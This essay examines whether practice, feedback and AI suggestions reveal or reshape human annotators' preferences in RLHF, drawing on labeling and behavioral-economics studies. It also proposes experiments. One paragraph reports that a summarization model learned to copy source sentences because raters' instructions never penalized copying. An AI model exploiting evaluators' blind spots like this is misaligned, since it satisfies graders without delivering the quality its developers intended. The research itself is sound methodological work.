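Researchers could settle much of this by randomly assigning who gets experience. They would recruit everyone at once and give them the same instructions. Half would spend 20 hours over four weeks comparing AI responses, without feedback or calibration sessions. The other half would spend the same hours on unrelated paid work, such as transcribing audio. After a day's rest, everyone would judge the same new set of pairs, and again three days later with the left and right responses swapped and other pairs mixed in.

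The researchers should invite and pay people who quit during the four weeks to take the final test, or their absence will make the experienced group look better than it is. Each person should see the pairs in a different order, which makes it harder to work together. Some pairs should include a serious error late in the tidier response, to reveal whether annotators are taking shortcuts.

If the experienced group repeats more of its own choices and catches at least as many of these errors, practice has probably made its judgments more reliable. If it repeats more choices but catches fewer errors, its members have probably stopped reading carefully. Experienced annotators might also repeat more of their own choices without agreeing more with each other, which would suggest that each has settled into a personal standard.

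The experiment would not have to be large. Suppose the inexperienced group repeats 68% of its choices, the rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, and practice raises this to 75%. About 650 repeated pairs in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 20 repeats per person, each group would need 33 people, though 60 would be safer because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. Paying 60 people in each group $14 an hour for 20 hours of work would cost about $34,000 in total, a small fraction of the price of a commercial contract for preference data.

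## Whether feedback rounds teach the rubric or reveal preferences

The experiment just described would withhold feedback, which commercial projects rarely do. Feedback can raise agreement either by helping annotators notice what they prefer or by telling them what someone else prefers, so researchers need evidence other than agreement to tell which happened.

### What feedback can tell an annotator

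Feedback can contain four kinds of information:

- a reference answer, such as the label that a researcher chose
- colleagues' answers
- the annotator's own contradictions, such as a pair she labeled differently on two days
- the consequences of her choice, such as whether the code she preferred runs

Explaining a reference label can help reveal an annotator's preference when the explanation includes a fact she missed, but not when it settles a trade-off for her. Suppose she chooses a warm answer about a medicine over a curt one, and the reference label favors the curt one. She learns nothing about her own preferences from the label alone. If she is told that the warm answer gives the wrong dose, she will probably change her mind by her own standards, because she wanted a correct answer all along. If she is told that the company likes short answers, she learns only the company's policy.

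Colleagues' answers affect an annotator in much the same way. If she hears that three people chose the other response, she may look again and find the error they saw, or she may just change her answer to match theirs. A developer can reduce the pressure to conform by telling her only that people disagreed. A general calibration session, like the one in Markiewicz and colleagues' study, can have a similar effect.

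Showing a labeler her own contradictions doesn't expose her to anyone else's opinion, so it is the best candidate for feedback that reveals her preferences. If she favored warmth on Monday and brevity on Thursday, she has to work out which matters more to her. But she might instead adopt a rule, such as always choosing the shorter answer, just to avoid further contradictions.

Participants in the Allais experiment saw the results of their choices. The most similar feedback for annotators is to experience the consequences of a poor response, which is sometimes possible on a small scale. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) describes having labelers write down what they took each summary to mean before they read the original post. A labeler could then discover that a summary had misled her, as it would have misled a real reader, without anyone telling her which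 summary to prefer.

### From loose instructions to close supervision

Despite these differences, AI laboratories came to rely mainly on reference answers. An early OpenAI project, described in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019), shows why. The researchers trained a language model on the choices of workers hired through the data company Scale AI. They gave the workers written instructions and about 100 comparisons that the researchers had labeled themselves. The researchers agreed with each other on about 60% of four-way comparisons. According to the paper's main text, they agreed with the workers only 46% of the time on summaries and 38% on which story continuation was the most positive.

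The model learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which it did 71% of the time when summarizing Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Workers still preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. Their instructions listed inaccuracy and repetition as faults to penalize but did not mention copying, and copied sentences are usually true. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the workers had not evaluated the quality the researchers wanted the model to learn. They also noted that copying is easy to check, so workers who looked mainly for copied text could work quickly.

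The workers also preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the human-written summary. A year later, Stiennon and colleagues found the same preference among their own labelers, and generally agreed with the labelers when they checked the comparisons themselves. So at least some of what looked like a failure to understand the task may have been sound judgment that the researchers had not expected.

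Stiennon and colleagues nevertheless supervised their labelers much more closely. They first compared many summaries themselves, discussed disagreements with a few hired labelers, and then wrote instructions for a larger group. New labelers went through paid training, in which they sometimes learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Only those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough could stay. During the main work, 10% to 20% of each labeler's comparisons came from a shared pool, so the researchers could show them disagreements. The researchers also answered questions in a chat room, held office hours and dismissed the weakest labelers.

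These labelers agreed with the researchers on 77% of two-way comparisons, while the researchers agreed with each other on 73%. Chance-corrected agreement between labelers and researchers was 0.54, compared with 0.28 for summaries in the earlier project.

A simple model shows how well the labelers had matched the researchers' standard. Suppose the researchers share one standard, and each follows it with probability q on any comparison. Then q² + (1 − q)² = 0.73, so q is about 84%. If labelers follow the same standard with probability s, their agreement with the researchers is:

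0.84 × s + 0.16 × (1 − s) = 0.77

This gives s = 90%, so the labelers would have applied the researchers' standard more reliably than the researchers did, but the margins of error (two points for the 77% and four for the 73%) are too wide to be sure.

It is also unclear how much the feedback contributed, because the researchers changed the instructions, hiring and supervision at the same time, and dismissing labelers can raise agreement on its own. Selecting for agreement did not clearly improve the data either. Leaving out labelers who agreed less with the researchers did not make the reward model more accurate, though this may be partly because it was trained on less data.

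Discussion had a larger effect than any of this. The researchers agreed on about 95% of the comparisons they had discussed, against 65% to 80% otherwise. Some may have noticed details they had missed, while others may have deferred to a more confident colleague, and the agreement rate doesn't distinguish between the two.

Ouyang and colleagues screened applicants for InstructGPT labeling work partly by their agreement with the researchers (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Those hired agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group from the same vendors, who took no screening test and produced no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. Screening for agreement with the researchers therefore did not make labelers agree more with each other. The screening may have had other benefits, since it also tested whether applicants could spot harmful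 content.

The InstructGPT labelers also had to switch from putting helpfulness first when they produced training data to putting truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. People who can switch priorities on request are applying a rubric, regardless of their own preferences.

### Newer ways to check annotators

More recent work looks for checks that depend less on one expert's taste. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, propose comparing annotators with themselves. In their model, an annotator judges a share η of pairs carefully and guesses on the rest. Her expected agreement rates are:

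- with an expert: 1/2 + c × η / 2
- with her own earlier labels: 1/2 + (1 − δ) × η / 2

Here c depends on how clear-cut the pairs are and how closely the expert's leanings match those of careful annotators. The other new term, δ, is the chance that a careful annotator's second label is effectively a guess.

Suppose careful people split 70 to 30 on a typical pair, and the expert is as likely as anyone to side with the majority. Then c = 4 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.16. A perfectly careful annotator agrees with the expert 58% of the time and one who always guesses agrees 50%, so the expert check barely distinguishes them. If δ is 0.2, the careful annotator agrees with herself 90% of the time. Liu and colleagues estimate that for three of four preference datasets, even an ideal expert check would need 100 to 500 labels per annotator to work reasonably well.

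Their scheme measures how carefully annotators work and does not try to teach them anything. It would also pass an annotator who always picks the longer response, but it would not push her toward anyone else's taste.

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) uses reference answers only for easy pairs. These are the pairs for which a reward model's predictions are most certain, and annotators who do well enough on them earn a bonus. Few careful annotators should have to misreport a preference to earn it. In an experiment with 90 annotators, those who answered all these questions correctly also scored higher on ordinary pairs than those who didn't. The gap was smaller when annotators were instead grouped by their answers to questions that simply told them which option to select.

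A high score on ordinary preference pairs shows only that an annotator agrees with labels someone else gave. The reward model's certainty also comes from earlier annotators' labels. Such a test may therefore favor new annotators who share earlier annotators' preferences, especially if developers use it to decide whom to keep.

### Whose judgment a label should express

Whether feedback should teach the rubric depends on the annotators' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Annotators may extend the designers' judgments to cases the designers have no time to decide. They may provide evidence about facts or about what people in general think. Or they may represent the public, much as a jury or a small legislature does, and so have authority to decide how the system should behave.

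The same correction has a different effect in each role:

| Role | Example question | Effect of moving her toward the designers' answer |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Which response fits company policy better? | The training has worked |
| Evidence about facts | Which response is more accurate? | Useful if the designers are right |
| Evidence about preferences | Which response would most users prefer? | The label says less about users |
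| Authority | Should the assistant be allowed to say this? | The designers are deciding for the public |

In the extension role, feedback is meant to teach annotators the rubric, so it doesn't need to reveal their preferences. When annotators provide evidence about preferences or exercise authority, the same teaching contaminates the data. When they provide evidence about facts, some teaching is acceptable. A developer can reasonably teach them how to check a citation, but if it also tells them which citations are correct, their labels are no longer independent evidence.

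Coyne places all three OpenAI projects in the extension role. The InstructGPT researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. In a 2022 Anthropic project, researchers mostly let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not select them for agreement. Coyne classifies these workers as sources of evidence, but notes that the researchers discussed hard cases with them in a chat channel, so the workers' judgments partly reflected the researchers' views.

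Mixing roles can also mislead the public. A company might select and train annotators to agree with it, then present their labels as the judgment of ordinary people. Coyne warns that this would appear to shift responsibility for harmful outputs away from the company, even though the company still controlled the judgments.

InstructGPT's labelers had to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but the instruction did not say by whose standards. Some labelers may have guessed at company policy while others gave their own opinions. Coyne suggests that such confusion partly explains why annotators often disagree, but does not test this. If so, a feedback round could raise agreement just by clarifying which question to answer, without annotators discovering or changing a preference.

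Röttger and colleagues drew a similar distinction in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2022). In descriptive labeling, annotators give their own views, so the data can show how opinions differ. In prescriptive labeling, they apply one view that the project has chosen. In an experiment on hate speech, annotators with detailed guidelines agreed far more than those who gave their own opinions, while a short definition did not increase agreement. The higher agreement under detailed guidelines is not evidence that people's own opinions about hate speech were closer than they had seemed.

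Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions and choosing the annotators' role in each. A developer could then use reference answers to teach annotators its formatting policy, hire experts to judge medical accuracy, and ask a broad sample of users about tone without correcting them. This would be more complicated than collecting one overall preference, but it would limit each kind of feedback to the dimensions where it helps.

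### Two opposed rules for the same rewards

If feedback mainly revealed preferences, people with the same goals should not learn to follow opposite rules equally well. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught people opposite rules in a simple computer game.

The player drives a delivery vehicle around a grid. Each move on a plain road subtracts one point, and a coin adds one. Reaching the destination earns 50 points, and hitting a sheep loses 50. All participants learned these rewards and practiced driving. They then compared pairs of short paths that began at the same place, most of them three moves long.

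One group learned to choose the path with the higher score so far, meaning the points earned on the path. Another learned to choose the path with the higher possible final score, meaning the points earned on the path plus the most the vehicle could still earn from where the path ends. Because both paths start at the same place, this is also the path with less regret, meaning it loses fewer points compared with perfect play.

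The rules can conflict. Suppose the vehicle starts five moves from the destination, and the only coin nearby lies in the wrong direction:

- Path A ends on the coin, six moves from the destination. Its score so far is −3 + 1 = −2, and its best final score is −2 − 6 + 50 = 42.
- Path B heads straight for the destination and ends two moves away. Its score so far is −3, and its best final score is −3 − 2 + 50 = 45.

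The score-so-far rule favors A and the final-score rule favors B, although both use the same rewards.

Participants in the two trained groups practiced calculating the relevant score, then judged 12 practice pairs with feedback on whether they had applied the rule correctly. A third group learned neither rule. Each group had ten people, who each judged 50 new pairs without feedback. All three groups judged the same 500 pairs.

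They also ran a version with new participants, again ten per group, who learned a rule in the delivery game but then judged paths in a space-themed game with different rewards. The table shows how often people's choices matched each rule:

| Rule | Delivery game, untrained | Delivery game, trained | Space game, untrained | Space game, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score so far | 53.7% | 75.5% | 60.0% | 86.3% |
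| Best final score | 68.8% | 75.4% | 72.9% | 72.6% |

In the delivery game, training raised conformity to each of two conflicting rules to about 75%. The two groups cannot both have discovered the one correct way to judge paths, so an increase in conformity does not show that people have discovered a preference.

But when participants rated, on a seven-point scale, how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, the final-score group averaged 6.3 and the score-so-far group 4.2. Untrained people also made choices that matched the final-score rule more often. Training in that rule may have helped people do more accurately what they already wanted to do, while the other training taught many people to apply a rule they only partly accepted. Conformity rates after training were almost identical, so they can't be used to detect this difference.

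People agreed less with the score-so-far rule, yet training in it carried over to the new space game, while training in the final-score rule made no measurable difference there. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the final-score rule was too tiring to calculate after people had learned two games. People trained in that rule did find it harder to concentrate and rated their ability to apply it lower. The researchers also note that untrained people already followed the rule fairly often, which left less room for improvement. So a rule may carry over to a new task because it is easy to apply rather than because people believe in it.

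The experiment's final question named the rule, so the score-so-far group had to say which path had the highest score so far, while untrained people said which path they preferred. The results may therefore show only that people can follow an instruction. The researchers also replaced participants who failed comprehension or attention checks, and far more people failed in some groups than in others. In the delivery game, they excluded nine of 19 people from both the untrained group and the score-so-far group, but one of 11 from the final-score group. With only ten people per group, a few unusual participants could affect the results.

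Another of their experiments avoids the problem with the question by asking everyone which path showed better behavior. One group saw each path's score so far, another saw its regret, and a third saw neither. The researchers did not tell anyone to use these numbers. Conformity to the score-so-far rule was 75.3% among people who saw that score, against 48.6% among those who saw no numbers. For the regret rule, the figures were 75.8% and 55.9%. Each group had about 40 people, but they did not all judge the same pairs, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

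Even the wording of the question can affect people's answers. In a test that changed only the question, with nine people per group, conformity to the score-so-far rule was 65.2% when researchers asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" and 54.8% when they asked which path people preferred. Asking which path reflected "better decision-making" did not increase conformity to the final-score rule.

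Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues claim only that their methods change how people express what they want, so that the labels fit the assumptions of the system that learns from them. This is plausible in a game where everyone knows that a coin is worth one point. It can also be useful, because a system that assumes people judge only the score so far will misinterpret the labels of someone who is thinking about the final score. But in the delivery game, a system that assumed the score-so-far rule learned comparatively poorly from people trained in that rule. The researchers attribute this to a technical limitation of the method.

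The reply is harder to apply to comparisons of AI responses, because nobody gives annotators a table showing how many points warmth or brevity is worth. If an annotator learns to favor brief answers, researchers cannot check whether her underlying values stayed the same. Other studies that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite, however, support the distinction between preferences and their expression by showing that people who knew their choices would train an AI system sometimes overrode their own judgments to teach it norms they thought it should have.

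### Criteria that form during labeling

Feedback can reveal the annotator's standard or teach her the developer's, but sometimes neither of them has a settled standard yet. Kulesza and colleagues' *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning* (2014) describes how people refine their idea of a category as they label examples. Someone collecting web pages about gardening, for instance, may not decide whether a shop that sells greenhouses counts until she comes across one.

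In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar and colleagues found a similar pattern among people who grade the outputs of language models, and called it criteria drift. They explain that people need criteria to grade outputs, but grading helps them work out what their criteria are. For example, a person may not think to penalize needless apologies until she has read several of them.

Researchers who write rubrics go through the same process. Stiennon and colleagues compared many summaries before they wrote their instructions, and made their procedures more rigorous as the project went on. Feedback can therefore change the rubric as well as the annotator. For example, an annotator may ask about a case that the rubric does not cover, and the researchers then decide how to handle it and add a line to the rubric. If her labels become more consistent after that, she has learned a rubric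 that her own question helped to write.

Annotators may also discover a criterion they already had, or form one while labeling. Researchers could test which happens by randomizing the order of the examples and giving everyone the same pairs at the end. Suppose half the annotators start with confident answers that turn out to be wrong, and the other half start with cautious answers that are useless. If each annotator already has a stable view about confidence, the two halves should judge alike once they have seen enough of both kinds. If the view forms during labeling, those who started with the wrong answers may remain more suspicious of confidence.

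This affects how developers should interpret early labels. If an annotator had no view about apologies in the first week, her labels on apologetic responses were not careless mistakes. Relabeling those pairs later would apply her new criterion to them but would not recover what she thought in the first week.

### Suggestions that come before the judgment

Feedback normally comes after a label, but many annotation tools now show people an AI system's answer first. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested the effect with 410 annotators. The main task used 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about health and vaccine decisions. For each excerpt, annotators chose which of 20 themes applied, such as advice from family or mistrust of vaccines. Some annotators saw no suggestions, while others saw themes suggested by a language model, either in a plain list,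 in a list labeled as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the screen.

Five people labeled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Without suggestions, the majority's themes overlapped 40% with those of GPT-4, the model that produced most of the suggestions. With GPT-4's suggestions, the overlap was between 81% and 87%, depending on how they were displayed. When a theme counted only if all five people chose it, the overlap rose from 8% without suggestions to as much as 38% with highlighted ones. Telling people that the suggestions came from AI did not prevent the shift.

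Annotators also became more confident that they had done the task well, but they were no faster. They failed simple comprehension questions about as often with suggestions as without. A developer who looked only at agreement, confidence and comprehension would probably conclude that the suggestions had helped.

The suggestions may have helped to some extent. With 20 themes to consider, people can easily overlook one, and a suggestion may remind them of a theme they would have chosen after more thought. For example, annotators without suggestions applied the theme of basing decisions on data to four excerpts, while those with suggestions applied it to 19. Some of the additional 15 could be genuine cases that the first group missed. But the second group may also have accepted any suggestion that seemed plausible, much as people's bids followed prices under the shaping hypothesis. Schroeder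 and colleagues could not settle this, because the task has no agreed correct answers.

The suggestions also distorted the evaluation of the AI system. GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 when its answers were compared with labels from people who had seen no suggestions, but 0.79 when the same answers were compared with labels from people who had seen its suggestions. A developer who shows annotators a reward model's preferred response and then tests the model on their labels could overstate its accuracy in the same way.

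Choosing themes differs from choosing between two responses, and experts might resist suggestions better than these crowdworkers did. Still, it is safest for annotators to record their own choice before they see anyone else's. The developer can then show them the suggestion, let them revise the label, and keep both versions. The suggestion is probably helping if annotators revise mainly when it points to a factual error, but they are probably deferring to it if they revise just as often when researchers deliberately suggest the worse response.

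### Tests that separate the accounts

Researchers could learn more by teaching opposed rubrics and then asking people what they prefer. They would randomly assign annotators to four groups and first have everyone compare the same responses without a rubric. One group would then receive feedback from a rubric that favors brief answers, and another from a rubric that favors thorough ones. Annotators in the third group would see only where their own judgments contradicted each other, and those in the fourth would practice without feedback. Afterward, everyone would judge new pairs by their own preference, and the two rubric groups would also judge them by their rubric. The order of these two judgments should vary, since making one may affect the other.

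Suppose each group initially prefers the brief answer half the time. After training, the first group chooses it 80% of the time under its rubric and the second group 20% of the time. If both still choose it about half the time when giving their own preference, they have learned to apply a rubric without adopting it. If they instead choose it 60% and 40% of the time, the feedback has also changed what they say they prefer. If both groups' own preferences shift in the same direction despite opposite feedback, they have probably learned something about the answers or about themselves that did not come from the rubric.

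The experiment would need more people than the ten per group in the delivery game. Researchers would need about 94 independent labels per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 40%. If each person judges 50 pairs and the correlation between labels from the same person is 0.2, that would require about 20 people per group.

A second test would use pairs that the rubric does not cover. If the rubric concerns only length, researchers could ask people to compare equally long jokes, then repeat the same comparisons a few days later. A group that has learned only the rubric should be no more consistent on the jokes than the group that practiced without feedback. If it is more consistent, the feedback may have taught a more general skill, such as reading carefully or noticing one's own reactions. The pairs must lie entirely outside the rubric because people can easily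 carry a simple rule into a new setting, as they did with the score-so-far rule in the space game.

Finally, researchers should test people again several weeks after feedback stops, without a bonus for matching a reference. If the brief and thorough groups drift back toward their original preferences, the feedback's influence was temporary. If the groups still differ, the influence has lasted, but it could reflect habit as easily as conviction. To find out which, researchers could show each person the best case for the opposite rubric and let them revise their choices. Someone following a habit should be easier to persuade than someone who has found out what she wants.

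## Why consistent judgments can still be arbitrary or mistaken

An annotator who labels out of habit can be as consistent as one who has found out what she wants. A developer who measures only agreement cannot tell the two apart, however much practice and feedback the annotators have had.

### What consistency and validity measure

An annotator is consistent if she gives the same pair the same label each time and her labels for different pairs fit a single ranking. Validity depends on how well her labels reflect a target outside them, such as which answer would help the person who asked. The developer has to name that target before anyone can judge validity, because the same labels may be good evidence of which answers sound friendly but poor evidence of which are accurate.

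Suppose each label matches an annotator's usual choice with probability q, as in the formula for retest agreement, and her usual choice is the better response on a share v of pairs. The share of her labels that are right is then:

v × q + (1 − v) × (1 − q)

An annotator who nearly always picks the longer response might give her usual label 98% of the time, with that label being right for 60% of comparisons. If she labeled the same comparisons again, she would repeat 96% of her labels, but only about 60% of them would be right. A careless annotator with sound judgment might give her usual label only 80% of the time, but that label would always be right. She would repeat 68% of her labels, and 80% of them would be right. Taking the majority of each annotator's repeated labels would correct many of the careless annotator's errors but barely improve the first annotator's accuracy.

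An annotator can label every pair the same way each time and still be wrong about any share of them. Very accurate labels, however, do have to be fairly consistent. If 95% of her labels are right and the correct answers stay the same, at least 90% of her repeated labels must match, because two labels for a pair can differ only if one of them is wrong.

### An arbitrary start

Labels can agree because they all follow from the same arbitrary first answer. *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) describes six experiments in which an irrelevant number, called an anchor, influenced people's first valuation, and their later valuations were consistent with the first.

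In the first experiment, 55 business students said whether they would buy each of six products, including wine and a cordless keyboard, for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number. They then stated the most they would pay. Their answers could lead to a real purchase, so they had reason to be honest. Students with numbers in the top fifth offered $56 on average for the keyboard, compared with $16 from those in the bottom fifth. Yet any one student's prices would have looked sensible, since more than 95% of students valued the keyboard above a trackball and the better wine above the ordinary one.

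Practice did not remove the effect. In the second experiment, 132 people heard an unpleasant noise for 30 seconds. The researchers asked some of them whether they would listen again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. Participants then named the lowest payment they would accept to hear the noise for 10, 30 and 60 seconds, pricing each length three times for real money. The 50-cent group asked for 60 cents on average and the 10-cent group for 40. Both groups asked for more when the noise was longer, but the gap between them did not narrow significantly over the nine rounds, even though everyone had heard the noise before pricing it.

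Auctions did not remove the anchor's effect either. When 53 students bid against each other in small groups, bids within each group grew more alike over nine rounds, but the high-anchor groups did not move closer to the low-anchor groups. For the 60-second noise, bids averaged $2.11 in the high-anchor groups and $0.67 in the low-anchor groups. A researcher who watched only one group might have taken the growing agreement as a sign that its members were discovering what the noise was worth to them.

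The first number also mattered more than the most recent one. In another experiment, 44 students priced three different noises, considering 10 cents before the first, 50 before the second and 90 before the third, or the same amounts in reverse order. For the last noise, those who started with 10 cents asked for 45 cents and those who started with 90 asked for 63, even though the first group had just considered 90 cents and the second group 10. If annotators behave similarly, the first few pairs in a project could influence their standards for a long time.

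Anchoring may affect comparisons less than prices. After one of the experiments, participants ranked the noise among ten other annoyances, such as just missing a bus, and the anchor had no detectable effect on its rank. Anchoring, like the price-following in auctions, may therefore affect ratings of how much better A is than B more than it affects plain choices between them. But the anchor did affect choices in the last experiment, where people chose between a drink containing vinegar and noises of various lengths. Those who had first considered one minute of noise would endure up to 82 seconds on average to avoid the drink, and those who had considered three minutes would endure up to 162 seconds. *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, a follow-up by the same researchers, reports that people sometimes have no prior sense of whether an experience is good or bad, even after sampling it.

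Economists dispute how large anchoring effects are. Tufano and two co-authors repeated part of the 2003 work and, according to the Nottingham School of Economics, found a more modest effect. Uri, Joe and Leif (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, a post on the blog Data Colada, reply that the new results were entirely consistent with the original ones. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020), in *Anchoring in Economics*, reviewed 53 studies and note that early studies found strong effects, while later ones found weaker, less consistent effects. Li, Weigel and colleagues (2024), in the replication package for *Underpowered studies and exaggerated effects*, report a larger repeat of a different anchoring study. The original study found that an anchor raised bids by 31%, while the repeat found an increase of 3.4%, with a margin of error that included zero.

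Anchors therefore probably move valuations less than the 2003 figures suggest. But even a weak anchor can cause a lasting error that repeated labeling will not reveal.

Early choices can also affect how sure people feel. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, had 84 students choose between unpleasant sounds that differed in loudness, length and the points they earned. One group began with 20 easy choices, in which the two sounds differed only in points. Another began with 20 hard choices that involved trade-offs. Everyone then made the same 45 comparisons and rated the sounds. The easy-choice group was more confident in its preferences, but its choices did not match its later ratings any better. Hoeffler and Ariely conclude that hard choices stabilize preferences more, though the total number of contradictions did not differ significantly between the two groups.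 Annotators who train on obvious examples might similarly become confident without having worked out any trade-offs.

In a further study, 39 students made 12 choices, each among three of six microwave ovens, then rated all six. The share of choices that contradicted their ratings fell from 60% in the first half to 49% in the second. Choosing at random would have produced about 67%, so even the later choices were far from settled. The later choices were also made closer in time to the ratings, so they would have matched the ratings better even if the students' tastes had simply drifted.

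### Options people stop trying

People with real, stable preferences can also settle on the wrong choices. Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2019), in *Preference Discovery*, start from the discovered preference hypothesis and ask how much people would discover about their preferences. In their account, people learn how much they like something only by trying it, and trying it means giving up something else. They begin with a rough guess about each option. If the guess is too high, they try the option, are disappointed and correct the guess. If it is too low, they may never try the option and so never correct it. Eventually they stop experimenting, and their choices look stable even if some of these errors remain.

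The researchers tested this with 646 online participants, who bought imaginary fruit over 10 or 20 rounds to earn points they could convert into money. Bread was always available and worth 65 points. Each of ten fruits had a fixed value between 50 and 80 points, but participants saw only a guess at that value, which could be wrong by up to 25 points in some groups and 49 in others. Once they bought a unit of a fruit, they learned its true value.

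Suppose bread is worth 65 points, and a shopper guesses that a fruit is worth 55 when it is actually worth 75. She keeps buying bread, loses 10 points each time, and never discovers her mistake. If she guesses 75 and the fruit is actually worth 55, she buys it once, loses 10 points, and goes back to bread.

Of the participants who played 20 rounds, 75% tried nothing new in the last five. By then, only 50% had tried every fruit and 58% had tried every fruit worth more than bread. The starting guesses were about right on average, but by the end participants undervalued the fruits they had never tried by an average of 15 points.

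The loss was small, with participants earning 95.4% of the maximum in the last of the 20 rounds. Some of it probably came from ordinary mistakes, because in 21% of all choices participants bought something they knew to be worth less than another item on offer. Delaney and colleagues expect larger losses when the choices matter more, as with houses or jobs, or when people cannot judge something even after using it. An answer about tax law may be an example of the latter.

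The experiment shows that if people have fixed preferences, their choices can be stable without reflecting them. It did not test whether people have such preferences in real life, because the researchers assigned the values.

Annotators have some protection from this problem because they see both responses whether or not they expect to like them. But an annotator who expects to dislike long answers may stop reading them after two lines and never learn that some are worth reading. Training can also make a style rare in later comparisons if it loses early ones. If annotators reject dry, precise answers in the first week because the examples are poor, they may never see good ones. To prevent this, developers could keep including a few responses in styles that the reward model scores low.

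### A stable misreading

An annotator may also know what she prefers but answer the wrong question. For example, she might always read "helpful" as "informative". If the more informative response is the less helpful one in 25% of pairs, and she makes no other mistakes, she will get a quarter of her labels wrong and give the same labels if asked again.

Asking her why she chose a response may not solve this, because her explanation may be unreliable. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested annotators for choice blindness, which is a failure to notice that someone has swapped one's choice for another. Fifty people recruited through Prolific each compared 20 pairs of AI responses from a public Anthropic dataset. After half of their choices, they had to justify the choice on a page that displayed a single response. This was usually the response they had picked, but on four of these pages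 Wu secretly displayed the one they had rejected.

Participants picked between two answers, and 200 times the page then displayed the one they had not picked. They failed to point out 91% of these swaps, and 39 of the 50 participants never objected. One had picked an answer explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star. When the page displayed the other answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

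The written justifications give a more mixed picture:

| What the justification referred to | Swaps |
|---|---|
| The swap itself | 18 (9%) |
| Content of the response the participant had chosen | 69 (34.5%) |
| Content of the response swapped in | 42 (21%) |
| Nothing specific | 71 (35.5%) |

Only the 42 cases in the third row clearly show people inventing reasons for a choice they had not made. In the 69 cases where the justification fit the original choice, participants seem to have remembered something about that choice. Some participants may have noticed a swap but said nothing, perhaps because they thought it was a technical fault. Nine who had never objected described the swaps in a questionnaire afterward. Language models did most of the sorting, although people checked the results.

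The study therefore shows that a fluent explanation is weak evidence of what led to a choice, but not that annotators are generally unaware of their reasons. Participants could no longer see the two responses side by side, so to notice a swap they also had to remember a text they had just read for the first time. Commercial annotators can often see both responses throughout the task.

The results also don't show how firm the original choices were. Participants made each choice before the swap, so 91% is not an error rate for labels. Someone with a firm preference might ignore an odd page, and someone who had chosen at random would have no reason to object. Many preferences were probably weak, since participants agreed with the dataset's own labels 56% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. But they judged each pair only once, so Wu could not check whether they would choose the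 same response again. A follow-up study could repeat the pairs on another day and test whether people object more often to swaps of choices they make consistently.

Wu also tested how wrong labels affect reward models. With a small model, reversing a random 30% of the training labels reduced accuracy on test pairs by only 4.5 percentage points, but it changed which response the model preferred in about 20% of those pairs. Reversing the same number of labels on the closest training pairs changed the model's preference in about 40%. A misreading that mainly affects close comparisons could therefore do more damage than the same number of random errors. Accuracy tests would not reveal this damage if the people who labeled the test pairs shared the misreading.

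### Whether there is a true preference to find

An annotator who misreads the instructions makes a mistake because the developer wanted something else. It is less clear what she gets wrong when the first pair she happens to see sets her standard, because she may have had no standard before. Economists and psychologists disagree about whether people have true preferences independent of such influences.

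Kahneman objected in 1996 that Plott's hypothesis treats rational choices as normal and only errors as needing a psychological explanation. He compared this to studying only optical illusions. People overestimate distances in fog because they use blur as a cue for distance, and the same cue helps them judge distances correctly on a clear day. By the same reasoning, an annotator's consistent labels need explaining as much as her reversals do. She may be consistent because she knows what she wants or because she always relies on the same cue.

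Sugden agreed with this criticism and was surprised that Kahneman also supported libertarian paternalism, the idea that policy should steer people toward what they would really want while leaving them free to choose. Sugden thought the idea assumed the same hidden, coherent preferences that Kahneman had rejected. The two argued about it by email in 2015.

Kahneman replied that people often feel that some of their answers express their "true self" better than others, such as answers they give calmly or after time to think. In one of his examples, people considered whether to buy a theater ticket after losing the original ticket, and whether to buy one after losing the same amount of cash. Those who considered the lost ticket first often switched from not buying to buying when they came to the lost cash. Those who considered the lost cash first chose to buy and kept that answer for the lost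 ticket. If people had only wanted to appear consistent, both groups should have kept their first answer. The pattern suggests that they found buying the more convincing answer, although Kahneman described this as an informal observation.

Kahneman also accepted that sometimes neither answer feels truer. People who realize that they chose differently because one question described lives saved and the other lives lost often don't know what to say. The preferences he had in mind can therefore have gaps and need not satisfy the standard theory of rational choice.

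Sugden objected that even this limited view assumes people have a steady opinion about which situation brings out their true self, when that opinion may itself depend on the situation. For example, a person may feel when calm that last night's dessert wasn't what they really wanted, then feel the same way about their diet at dinner. Sugden regards the idea of a true self as the basic problem.

Developers can use Kahneman's observation in annotation without settling this dispute. When feedback shows an annotator her contradictions, the developer can ask which label she stands by. She should have both responses in front of her, since Wu's participants often defended whatever they thought they had chosen. Wu also cites earlier experiments in which people's later choices shifted toward faces they wrongly believed they had picked. If she endorses the same label whichever one she sees first, and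 again on another day, the label is reasonable to learn from. If her answer keeps changing, the developer should record that she has no settled preference on that pair.

### Checks beyond consistency

To find errors that repetition misses, developers have to change whatever is keeping the labels stable.

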